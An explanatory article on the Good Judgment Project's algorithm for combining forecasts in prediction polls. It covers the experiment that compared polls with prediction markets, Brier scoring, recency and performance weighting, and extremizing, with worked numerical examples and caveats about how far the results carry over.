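# Pavel Atanasov and the Good Judgment Project's algorithm for combining forecasts in prediction polls

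## Prediction polls and the experiment that compared them with markets

In a prediction poll, organisers ask many people for the probability of a future event, combine the answers by formula into a single probability (aggregation), and score each person's accuracy once the outcome is known. Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist, helped build a formula for this at the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. The formula favours recent forecasts, gives more weight to forecasters who have been accurate and who update often, and pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Much of the evidence for it comes from a large experiment that compared prediction polls with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast.

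### Polls and the Brier score

A prediction poll asks people what they think will happen and how likely it is, whereas an opinion poll asks what they want or how they will vote. Atanasov, writing in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, traced the idea to weather forecasters, who issue probabilities every day and soon find out how they did. In Atanasov's example, a participant gives Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, and hundreds of other people enter their own estimates. Participants can update their forecasts as news arrives, so the organisers have a mix of recent and old forecasts and need a rule for combining them into one number. The simplest rule is the simple mean, which counts everybody equally.

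Both the tournament and the experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes/no question it adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", and lower is better. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, work it through for a forecast of 70%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98.

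A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 2, and anyone who answers 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens. (Some publications count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every figure.)

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42. Reporting 90% would give a score of 0.02 if the event happened but 1.62 if it didn't, and the expected score would worsen to 0.50. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". On questions that stay open for months, the researchers score the forecast in force on each day and average over the days, so a forecaster who reaches the right answer early does better than one who reaches it just before the question closes.

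### Why economists expected markets to win

A prediction market produces a probability from trades, without anyone having to state one. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The experiment used a continuous double auction, in which buyers post the prices they are willing to pay, sellers post the prices they are willing to accept, and a trade goes through whenever two of these meet. The latest trading price is the forecast, so if the contract last traded at $60, the market's probability is 60%, assuming traders are neutral about risk.

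The profit motive pushes prices towards accuracy. Someone with good evidence that the true chance is 75% expects to gain $15 on every contract bought at $60, and the buying drives the price up. People with evidence on the other side sell and drive it down. The price settles where the optimists' buying balances the pessimists' selling, which, as Dana and colleagues point out, differs from an average or a vote count. Markets also give skilled traders more influence, because those who are often right build up earnings and can move later prices more.

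Goel and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, trace this idea back at least to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw prices as a summary of many people's scattered beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, make the stronger claim that in a truly efficient market the price is the best available forecast, and no mixture of polls and other information can improve on it. They doubted that any real market is literally efficient, but the markets' record looked good. In the last week before each of four US presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, missed the candidates' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, against 2.1 points for the final Gallup poll. At Hewlett-Packard, an internal market forecast printer sales better than the company's usual process did. Philip Tetlock, the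 psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory markets "should 'always win'".

The evidence for markets was limited, though. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conceded that beating a mechanical reading of opinion polls is a weak test. When they compared a market in US economic statistics with the average of about 50 professional forecasters, they found no meaningful difference in accuracy, although they had only 11 to 16 data releases per series. Laboratory results are mixed. Healy and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction markets*, found that a repeated poll beat a double auction when there were few traders and the information was complex. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave each participant a different piece of the information needed to value an asset and found that double-auction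 prices clearly beat means and medians.

Another weakness of comparisons outside the laboratory was that people chose whether to trade. Those who did may have known more or cared more than people who answered a survey. To find out whether the method makes the difference, researchers have to randomly assign people to trade or to answer a survey.

### The tournament and the team

The opportunity came from *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ACE sought new techniques to "elicit, weight, and combine the judgments of many intelligence analysts", and it listed mathematical aggregation among the areas where it wanted innovation. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the four tournaments that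 followed over four years, in which five university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to questions about elections, pandemics, negotiations and economic shocks. One early question asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 events, and it won every year. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data to the public.

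Atanasov finished a doctorate at Penn in 2012 and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher with Mellers and Tetlock until 2015, then moved to Pytho, a decision science and prediction company which Atanasov and Regina Joseph co-founded. Atanasov was lead author of the paper that compared polls with markets, but the algorithm was joint work. That paper has eight authors, and Mellers and colleagues also cite papers led by Jonathan Baron and Ville Satopää for the mathematics of combining forecasts.

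The tournament victory also doesn't show what the algorithm can do by itself. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the win to training against cognitive biases, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, elite teams of "superforecasters" (the top 2% of each year's participants), and well-tuned aggregation. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) puts the project's lead over the control forecast, an average of ordinary forecasters, at more than 60%, a figure that reflects all of these factors together. *Research summary prediction polling*, an independent digest of the project's papers, gives separate estimates from the project's early experiments: about 10% for training, 10% for teamwork, and 35% for the aggregation algorithm relative to an unweighted average. By those estimates, the algorithm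 contributed the most of the three but accounted for far from all of the project's lead.

### The experiment

Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, report the direct comparison. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of the tournament, each about ten months long. The researchers assigned every participant at random to one of three conditions:

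- a prediction market, run as a continuous double auction, which ranked traders by their earnings;
- an individual poll, in which people stated probabilities on their own and competed on Brier scores;
- a team poll, also ranked on Brier scores, in which groups of up to 15 people worked on their forecasts together.

The participants made roughly half a million predictions, by Atanasov's count in Scientific American. They did not include the superforecasters, because the researchers moved the top performers into a separate condition at the end of each season and recruited newcomers, as Atanasov explained to Penn Today. The polls therefore could not beat the market by having elite forecasters that it lacked. The volunteers were still not representative of the public. Among the 535 people assigned to trade in the tournament's third year, everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, 70% had postgraduate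 training and 80% were men, according to Dana and colleagues.

Whether polls or markets were more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. When they used the simple mean, market prices were more accurate in both seasons. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that team polls beat the market when the answers were combined with the algorithm. In an article for Scientific American, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. The claim in the paper's abstract covers only team polls, not polls of people forecasting alone.

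Participants were randomly assigned to markets or polls, so differences between the kinds of people who trade and the kinds who answer polls are unlikely to explain the results. The conditions still differed in what participants had to do, what they could see of one another's views, and how their input became a forecast.

The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. *Research summary prediction polling* reports the researchers' suggestion that traders are least sure of themselves at that stage, so buyers and sellers post prices far apart, few trades go through, and the latest price may reflect very little. Figures from the tournament's third year make this plausible. Dana and colleagues count some 37,000 completed trades on 113 yes/no questions that stayed open for 102 days on average, or about three trades per question per day. Polls avoid this problem because each participant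 can enter a forecast without finding somebody to take the other side.

### Limits of the comparison

The traders did not bet their own money. They competed for a place on the leaderboard and a chance to join the superforecasters, and in the third year those who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card regardless of how well they did. A defender of markets can fairly object that the experiment lacked the financial incentive that is supposed to make markets work.

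It is uncertain how much that matters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy and its collaborators, lists three studies of play money against real money. Two of them, on American football and European soccer, found no clear difference. The third found the two comparable for sports but real money more accurate for other events, which is more relevant here because the tournament was about geopolitics. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money market with prizes for the best traders, reported that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the large real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, though it has an obvious interest in that finding. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that nobody yet knew whether strong cash incentives and thousands of traders, instead of hundreds, would make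 markets more accurate than polls again.

Teamwork is the harder problem in crediting the algorithm. Poll forecasters in the winning condition worked in teams, where they could share information and question one another's reasoning, while traders all worked alone. Mellers and colleagues report that teams did significantly better than individuals in all four years of the tournament. Both collaboration and the algorithm therefore contributed to the team polls' lead over the market, and the main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

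Polls may also have had more room to improve than markets. Each season brought new designs and algorithms, and in 2019 Mellers and Tetlock recalled that they kept finding ways to make polls better while markets proved "stubbornly hard" to improve. Polls may respond better to tinkering, or a team of psychologists and statisticians may have been better placed to improve a poll than to run an exchange.

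## Favouring recent forecasts and better forecasters

The simple mean that lost to the market counts a careless guess from three months ago as much as a good forecaster's estimate from this morning. The first two steps of the algorithm replace it with a weighted average. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, a paper that Atanasov co-wrote, set out the formula. Each forecast counts in proportion to d × w^g, where:

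- d depends on the forecast's age and falls as the forecast gets older (temporal decay);
- w reflects the forecaster's record (performance weighting);
- g controls how strongly differences in w affect the result.

The algorithm multiplies each forecast by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights to get the combined probability. If everyone has the same d and the same w, the result is the simple mean. If g is 0, forecasters' records make no difference. If g is 1, a forecaster with twice the w counts twice as much, and if g is 4, sixteen times as much.

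In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project kept only the latest 20% of forecasts on each question, setting d to 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The team scaled w from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, and set the exponent g to 4. The best forecaster therefore had 10,000 times as much weight as the worst, compared with ten times if g had been 1.

The researchers fitted these values to an earlier season's data from other forecasters and scored each person only on questions that had resolved by the time the forecast was made. Otherwise the test would have been unfair to the market, because it is easy to find weights that work well on questions whose answers are already known.

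Later work used other settings. Huang and colleagues set w to 1 divided by the forecaster's average Brier score, so that someone averaging 0.2 gets twice the w of someone averaging 0.4. They searched for the best values of the other parameters in their own data. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, kept the latest 72% of forecasts, though they did not tune that figure for accuracy. The 20% setting suited one tournament, and a new platform would have to find its own value.

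### Fresh information or a larger crowd

Forecasts tend to get better as a question nears its end, partly because some outcomes are ruled out, as when baseball teams lose in the playoffs and can no longer win the World Series. New information also arrives, such as news of a sudden shortage that drives up the price of a commodity. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that average accuracy improved steadily over time on questions that stayed open for at least 12 weeks.

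Dropping old forecasts also shrinks the crowd, however, and a smaller crowd cancels out less of its members' individual errors. If those errors were independent, the typical error of an average would shrink with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting twenty forecasts to four would more than double it. The actual loss is smaller because forecasters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, describe the problem as weighing recency against a sufficient crowd size. The best cut-off depends on how many forecasts a question receives, since keeping the latest 20% leaves 200 forecasts out of 1,000 but only four out of twenty.

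A gentler method is to reduce each forecast's weight as it ages. With a half-life of ten days, for example, a ten-day-old forecast counts half as much as a new one, and a thirty-day-old forecast counts one eighth as much. This keeps every forecaster in the average, so the crowd stays larger, but it also keeps some outdated forecasts.

*Kairosis* (2024) objects that both methods ignore when the news arrived. Suppose a question asks whether a ceasefire will hold. In the first week, 100 people forecast, and ten more do so after fighting resumes two months later. The latest 20% is 22 forecasts, 12 of which were made before fighting resumed. A better rule would drop all 100 early forecasts, but keep them if nothing had happened in those two months. *Kairosis* proposes deciding how much of the past to keep by using change point detection, a statistical technique for finding when a series shifts.

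### A worked example

Suppose that twenty people have forecast an event. Sixteen of the forecasts are old and average 45%. The latest four are 60%, 70%, 80% and 40%, from people with very different records:

| Forecast | w | w^4 | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 4.2% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.4096 | 27.8% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 67.9% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.1% |

The simple mean of all twenty forecasts is 48.5%. Keeping only the latest 20% leaves the four in the table, whose mean is 62.5%. Weighting those four by w alone, with g at 1, gives 69.6%. Setting g to 4 raises the result to 76.3%, because the person with the best record now has about two thirds of the weight. (The algorithm's last step, extremizing, would push this further from 50%.)

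In the example, the two best forecasters hold 96% of the weight, so most of the benefit of having a crowd is lost. If the person who said 80% has a good record through luck, the exponent magnifies the effect of that luck. In a poll with hundreds of participants, the latest 20% would normally include many people with good records, and none of them would dominate. A lower g would be safer on a question that few people have answered.

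### Whether past accuracy is a good guide

Performance weighting works only if people who were accurate before tend to be accurate again, as they did in the Good Judgment Project. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves. After adjusting the scores for question difficulty, they found a correlation of 0.75 between forecasters' accuracy on one half and on the other.

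Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Chen, Chu, Mullen and Pennock that found no benefit from weighting forecasters by accuracy. One possible reason for such a result is that, over a small number of questions, a few lucky calls can put a mediocre forecaster at the top, and weights based on those calls then add error. The Good Judgment Project could measure skill unusually well because it had more than 100 questions a season and hundreds of active forecasters. The gain from weighting would probably be smaller in a poll that asks only ten questions a year.

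Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of what a person adds to a crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same answer while the twentieth gives a very different one. The twentieth may know something the others don't, but weighting by accuracy gives all twenty equal weight, so that person's forecast has little effect on the combined one. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measured each person's contribution, meaning how much the crowd's accuracy changes when that person is left out. They dropped everyone who made the crowd less accurate and weighted the rest by contribution. This beat an unweighted average in a test with 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events.

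Huang and colleagues also object that the formula gives a person the same weight on every subject. Someone who is good at forecasting Hungarian interest rates may be poor at forecasting when a British prime minister will resign. Separate weights for each subject would address this, but each weight would be noisier because it would be based on fewer questions.

### Why frequent updaters get more weight

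Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that the 2017 algorithm also gave more weight to people who had made more forecasts on the question. Frequent updaters already benefit from temporal decay, since a person who returns every week always has a forecast among the latest 20%. The extra weight is based on the further assumption that frequent updating is a sign of skill.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this on 515 forecasters and 481 questions from all four years of the tournament. The forecasters worked alone and could not see one another's answers. The researchers measured how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they re-entered the same number. For example, someone who says 25%, repeats 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average move of 28 percentage points. Typical participants averaged two forecasts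 per question, the original and one update.

To avoid circularity, the researchers measured these habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other. Update frequency had a correlation of −0.32 with the Brier score on the held-out questions, so frequent updaters tended to be more accurate. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people, and past accuracy is a much better predictor where it is available. But update frequency is more stable than accuracy, with a correlation between the two halves of 0.98 against 0.75, and organisers can observe it before any question has resolved.

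Forecasters who updated more often were noticeably more accurate. With other habits held at their averages, the researchers' model predicted a Brier score of 0.39 for an untrained forecaster who made 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 for one who made 2.8. Update frequency still predicted accuracy after the researchers took past accuracy into account, which supports using both in the weights.

Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others on their first forecasts, but they were more accurate later. Update frequency was the best predictor of the accuracy of a person's last forecast. Frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so their advantage most likely came from keeping up with events.

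Forecasters who made smaller updates were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45 between update size and Brier score on held-out questions. Most of their advantage was already present in their first forecasts, which were closer to the right answer and so needed less correction. Those who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

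This evidence does not prove that updating more often would make a given person more accurate. People who care about a question may both follow it closely and think harder about it. The closest thing to causal evidence comes from the project's randomly assigned training course. Trained forecasters were more accurate and updated about 15% more often, although the difference in updating could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that more frequent updating accounted for 17% of the benefit of training, but the margin of error included zero.

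Advising forecasters to make smaller updates could backfire. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller updates, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the updates 20 to 30% larger improved it by 0.3%.

Forecasting frequency may also be a weaker sign of accuracy among very active people. The superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and among 175 of them the link between frequency and accuracy was no longer statistically significant. The researchers say that the results may not carry over to fields such as professional sport or drug trials, where one event can justify a large change of mind.

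The original measure counted forecasts, so people could increase their weight in the combined forecast by entering the same number repeatedly. In the 2020 study, people who often confirmed their old forecasts were slightly less accurate than others with similar updating habits. A platform that rewards frequency should count only forecasts that differ from the person's previous one, though participants who know the rule could still make trivial changes.

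### Newcomers without a record

A new participant has no Brier scores and may wait months for the first ones on long-running questions. Researchers call this the cold start problem. Himmelstein and colleagues studied it with data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament in which teams combined human forecasts with statistical models. The organisers assigned forecasters to teams at random, so no team could gain an advantage by recruiting better people, and each team had only six to eight months to identify its good forecasters.

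In the first season, in 2018, volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes taking tests before they started. The tests covered reasoning with numbers and patterns, open-mindedness and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the differences in accuracy among 326 forecasters. This information is useful when nothing else is available, but once 20 questions had resolved, what people had done on the platform predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did.

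At first, the most useful part of that information was the number of forecasts a person had made. Past accuracy became the better predictor only after about 40 questions had resolved. The researchers controlled for how many different questions each person had answered, so some of the forecast count's predictive value came from people returning to the same question, which fits the findings on update frequency. The count's early advantage did not appear in the second season, when the team paid workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to make at least five forecasts per session. Past accuracy was the best predictor from the start of that season, perhaps because the pay rules made everyone about equally active.

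Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu also tested whether weights based on these predictions made the crowd more accurate. They ranked people by predicted skill, used the ranks as weights, and scored the combined forecasts on later questions:

| Weights based on | Brier score, season 1 | Brier score, season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unweighted) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests and background only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
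| Past performance only | 0.238–0.251 | 0.323–0.324 |
| Both | 0.236–0.242 | 0.325 |

Every kind of weighting beat the unweighted crowd. In the first season, weighting by test scores cut the Brier score by 12%, about as much as weighting by past performance. In the second season the gains were smaller, and weighting by test scores gave only about half the improvement of weighting by past performance. A platform can therefore start by weighting forecasters by their test scores and switch to their track records as questions resolve.

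The ranges in the table come from three ways of measuring past accuracy. The simplest adjusts only for the difficulty of each question. The others also allow for timing, because someone who forecasts only in the last week has an easier task than someone who forecasts three months ahead. Allowing for timing improved the crowd's accuracy in the first season but made almost no difference in the second. Most of the gain came from having some reasonable way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

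Organisers can also score newcomers against the crowd before outcomes are known. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a version in which a forecaster's proxy score is the squared distance between that person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast. In a test they report, researchers compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

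*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points to another advantage of this approach: the crowd's forecast can be a less noisy standard than the outcome. Even a perfectly judged forecast of 70% scores poorly in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen. But forecasters who are right when the crowd is wrong get poor proxy scores, so using these scores as weights pulls the combined forecast towards what most people already think.

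Better entry tests may reduce the need for such substitutes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, describes a short test from the Forecasting Research Institute, developed in work led by Himmelstein. The test predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. The 2018 tests predicted 14%, but the two figures come from different groups of people and different forecasting tasks.

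## Pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1

Extremizing starts from the weighted average, which came to 76.3% in the worked example. If p is that average, the new forecast is:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The exponent *a* controls how far the formula moves the combined forecast. If *a* is 1, the forecast stays the same. If *a* is above 1, it moves towards 0 or 1, and if *a* is below 1, it moves towards 0.5.

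The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning p / (1 − p). A probability of 76.3% is odds of about 3.22 to 1. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so it multiplies their logarithm, the log-odds, by a. With a at 2, odds of 3.22 to 1 become 10.4 to 1, and the forecast rises to 91.2%. The Brier scores change as follows:

| Outcome | Score at 76.3% | Score at 91.2% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.112 | 0.015 |
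| The event does not happen | 1.165 | 1.664 |

The possible loss is about five times the possible gain, so extremizing improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 84%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the true chance is 76.3%, extremizing worsens the expected score from 0.361 to 0.406. Extremizing makes sense only if there is reason to think that averages are too cautious.

In *The Good Judgment Project* (2012), an early report on the tournament, Ungar, Mellers and colleagues used values of a between 3 and 4, which would turn 76.3% into a forecast between 97.1% and 99.1%. They found that extremizing helped more than discounting old forecasts or weighting people by their test results. Averaging first and then extremizing worked much better than extremizing each person's forecast and then averaging. Taking the median of the forecasts was a close second.

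### Why averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that averaged forecasts are too close to 50% partly because the probability scale has ends. When the evidence justifies 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct odds of 9 to 1, another gives four times those odds, and a third gives a quarter of them. Their forecasts are 90%, 97.3% and 69.2%, with a mean of 85.5%. The median is still 90%, and averaging their log-odds also gives 90%.

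The median and the log-odds average do not solve the other problem, which is that each forecaster has only part of the available information. Forecasters who realize this sensibly stay closer to 50%. Averaging preserves their caution, even though the crowd knows more than any of its members. Ungar and colleagues describe a crowd in which half the people know nothing and answer 50%. If the other half say 90%, the mean is 70%.

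They expect this to matter more on some subjects than others. Experts can't forecast exchange rates much better than an ordinary reader of the Wall Street Journal, so a crowd has little hidden knowledge to combine. But when somebody has fixed an election in an obscure country, a few people know the result, while most forecasters have good reason to stay near 50%.

An average forecast can be too cautious even when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that individual forecasters were somewhat overconfident in the first two years. When they gave 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. But confident people often disagree, and the average of their forecasts can be near 50%. The more overconfident the individuals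 are, the less extremizing their average should need.

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that how far to push the combined forecast depends on how much information the forecasters share. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the coin land heads once and estimate the chance that it is two-headed. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so the odds that it was picked rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double again to 4:1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5.

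The extremizing formula gives exactly 4/5 when a is 2. When a is 1, it leaves 2/3 unchanged, which is correct for the shared flip. The two forecasts alone are not enough to tell which value of a to use.

Even when forecasters have separate evidence, the right value of a isn't always the number of forecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster who has seen one flip land heads gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If two forecasters have each seen a different flip land heads, their combined forecast should be 3/4, which corresponds to an a of about 1.6 rather than 2.

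The coin example also helps explain an apparent disagreement within the Good Judgment Project. Ungar and colleagues write that if every forecaster gives the same answer, one could argue for no extremizing at all. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, quote Baron's team saying that if everyone said 60% on the basis of different information, somebody who knew this could be much more confident. If ten people started at 50% and each moved to 60% on independent evidence, the combined forecast would be 98.3%, but it would stay at 60% if they had all moved because of the same article.

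Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar turn this into a general model. Each of N forecasters uses a share δ of all the information that bears on an event. Any two of them have a proportion λ of their information in common, and the whole crowd covers a share δ′. To match someone who knew everything the crowd knows, the average typically needs multiplying by:

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

The multiplication applies to probits, a scale that stretches both ends of the probability range much as log-odds do. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the information, the factor is 2.6 if they share none of it, 1.5 if they share half, and 1 if they share all. The right factor for a particular question varies around these values and can be below 1, but in the model a little extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt.

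### Teams and superforecasters

Teammates who exchange articles and arguments end up with much the same evidence, so their average forecast should need less extremizing than the average of people working alone. But the tournament's ordinary teams shared only some of what they knew. Mellers and colleagues note that the website did not systematically show members one another's forecasts. Team polls beat the market only with the algorithm, so at least part of it evidently still helped teams.

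Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, more directly tested the effect of sharing. They assembled crowds of ten from the tournament data and varied how many members came from the same team. They compared a plain average of probits with a Bayesian method that always treats some of the disagreement as a sign of separate information. When nearly all members were teammates, the plain average was more accurate. Their explanation is that teammates disagree mostly because of random error, and there is little separate information to recover.

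Superforecasters worked in teams and were very well informed, and Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that the average of the superforecasters' forecasts often needed little or no extremizing. The 2022 study's results are consistent with this, since averaging superforecasters' forecasts did as well as methods fitted to past results, except shortly before a question closed.

One test complicates this. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar applied their model to forecasts that 44 superforecasters made on 123 events during each question's first three days. On the 0-to-2 scale, the simple mean scored 0.264, the log-odds average 0.256 and their model, which extremizes, 0.246. Extremizing may have helped because the superforecasters had not yet had time to share what they knew. The model estimated the overlap in their information from the forecasts alone, so the researchers could not have tuned it to the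 results. Still, the 7% improvement over the simple mean on 123 questions could be partly luck.

### What extremizing adds to the other two steps

The 2022 study also separates forecasting error into three parts: bias (a systematic lean in one direction), noise (random error) and missing information. Simple averaging mostly reduces noise. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before the outcome, this reduction improved the Brier score by about 0.14. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by about 0.04, for a net improvement of 0.10.

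The researchers then rebuilt the algorithm's three steps on top of a probit average and tested every combination, predicting each question with settings fitted to the other questions. In the full version, temporal decay and performance weighting (which included update frequency) each accounted for about half of the noise reduction. The last step, pushing the forecast towards 0 or 1, accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. Used alone, this step was about as accurate as any combination of steps.

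Their last step was more flexible than the formula with *a* because it could also shift every forecast up or down. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from correcting a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate change. The step also sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, especially for untrained teams, where the researchers had the least data. They suspect it was fitting random patterns in past results.

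### Whether a fitted value carries over

Almost any set of past forecasts would have scored better with some value of a other than 1, so an improvement on old questions is weak evidence that the same value will help on new ones. The Good Judgment Project reduced this problem by fitting its settings to an earlier season. Still, Ungar and colleagues saw no reason to believe that their range of 3 to 4 would be best for every problem.

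Small samples are particularly misleading because the losses from extremizing are rare and large. If a perfectly calibrated crowd says 90% on each of 20 questions, setting a to 2 turns each forecast into 98.8%. This improves the score by 0.02 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.33 when it doesn't. Extremizing is therefore harmful on average, but it will look better if at most one of the 20 events fails to happen, which has a 39% chance. With 100 questions, the chance that extremizing looks better is still 6%.

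Mellers and colleagues describe one such surprise from the tournament. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. A forecast of 20% would have scored 1.28, and extremizing it to 5.9% would have worsened the score to 1.77.

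Evidence from another crowd comes from 899 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The analysis gave more weight to recent forecasts and compared several ways of combining them:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.244 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized by 1.60 | 0.224 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.232 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.222 |
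| Mean of log-odds, extremized from 50% by a factor from theory | 0.222 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized from 36% by a factor from theory | 0.212 |

Extremizing improved the mean of probabilities by 8% and the mean of log-odds by 4%. This difference fits the account by Baron and colleagues, since the mean of log-odds has less distortion to correct. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than extremizing. Without that weight, the mean of log-odds scored 0.260.

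The analyst chose 1.60 and 1.55 by looking at the same 899 questions, so those gains are probably overstated. The factor from theory is better evidence because it was not fitted to past outcomes. It comes from the guidance on extremizing in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). If each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last, the factor that does best in the worst case approaches 1.73 for large crowds. The theoretical factor did as well as the fitted value. However, the theory concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and the extension to log-odds is the analyst's own.

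A critic replied that Metaculus's forecasts were, by the site's own measure, 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a value of a based on the early years would now push them too far. The critic also doubted that extremizing suits a site where people can see one another's forecasts. When the critic repeatedly fitted a to the latest 100 questions and used it on later ones, extremizing performed almost the same as the median or the plain log-odds average over about 200 questions. The analyst found that a factor of 1.5 still helped on the most recent 330 questions, but only after trying a larger factor, which fell slightly short. On this evidence, Metaculus would now gain little from extremizing.

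AI Impacts reports one unnamed expert's harsher view that the gains from extremizing in the tournament were a fluke. That opinion deserves much less weight than the tests on held-out questions.

### Crowds that need the opposite correction

The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is the wrong starting point for many questions. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If forecasters say 30%, they have seen signs of rain. With a = 2, the standard formula lowers their forecast to 15.5%, even though their evidence favored raising it above 10%. Doubling the forecast's distance from 10% in log-odds instead gives 62%. This may be why the best result on Metaculus came from pushing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes". The analyst knew that share only in hindsight, but a site with a stable record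 could estimate it in advance.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that an average can be too extreme. Two experts who initially consider every default rate equally likely are estimating the chance that a borrower will default. Both have seen the record of one borrower who defaulted. Each has also seen one private record, a default for the first expert and a repaid loan for the second. The first says 75% and the second 50%, for an average of 62.5%. Together they have seen two defaults in three loans, which justifies only 60%. The average is higher because it counts the shared default twice.

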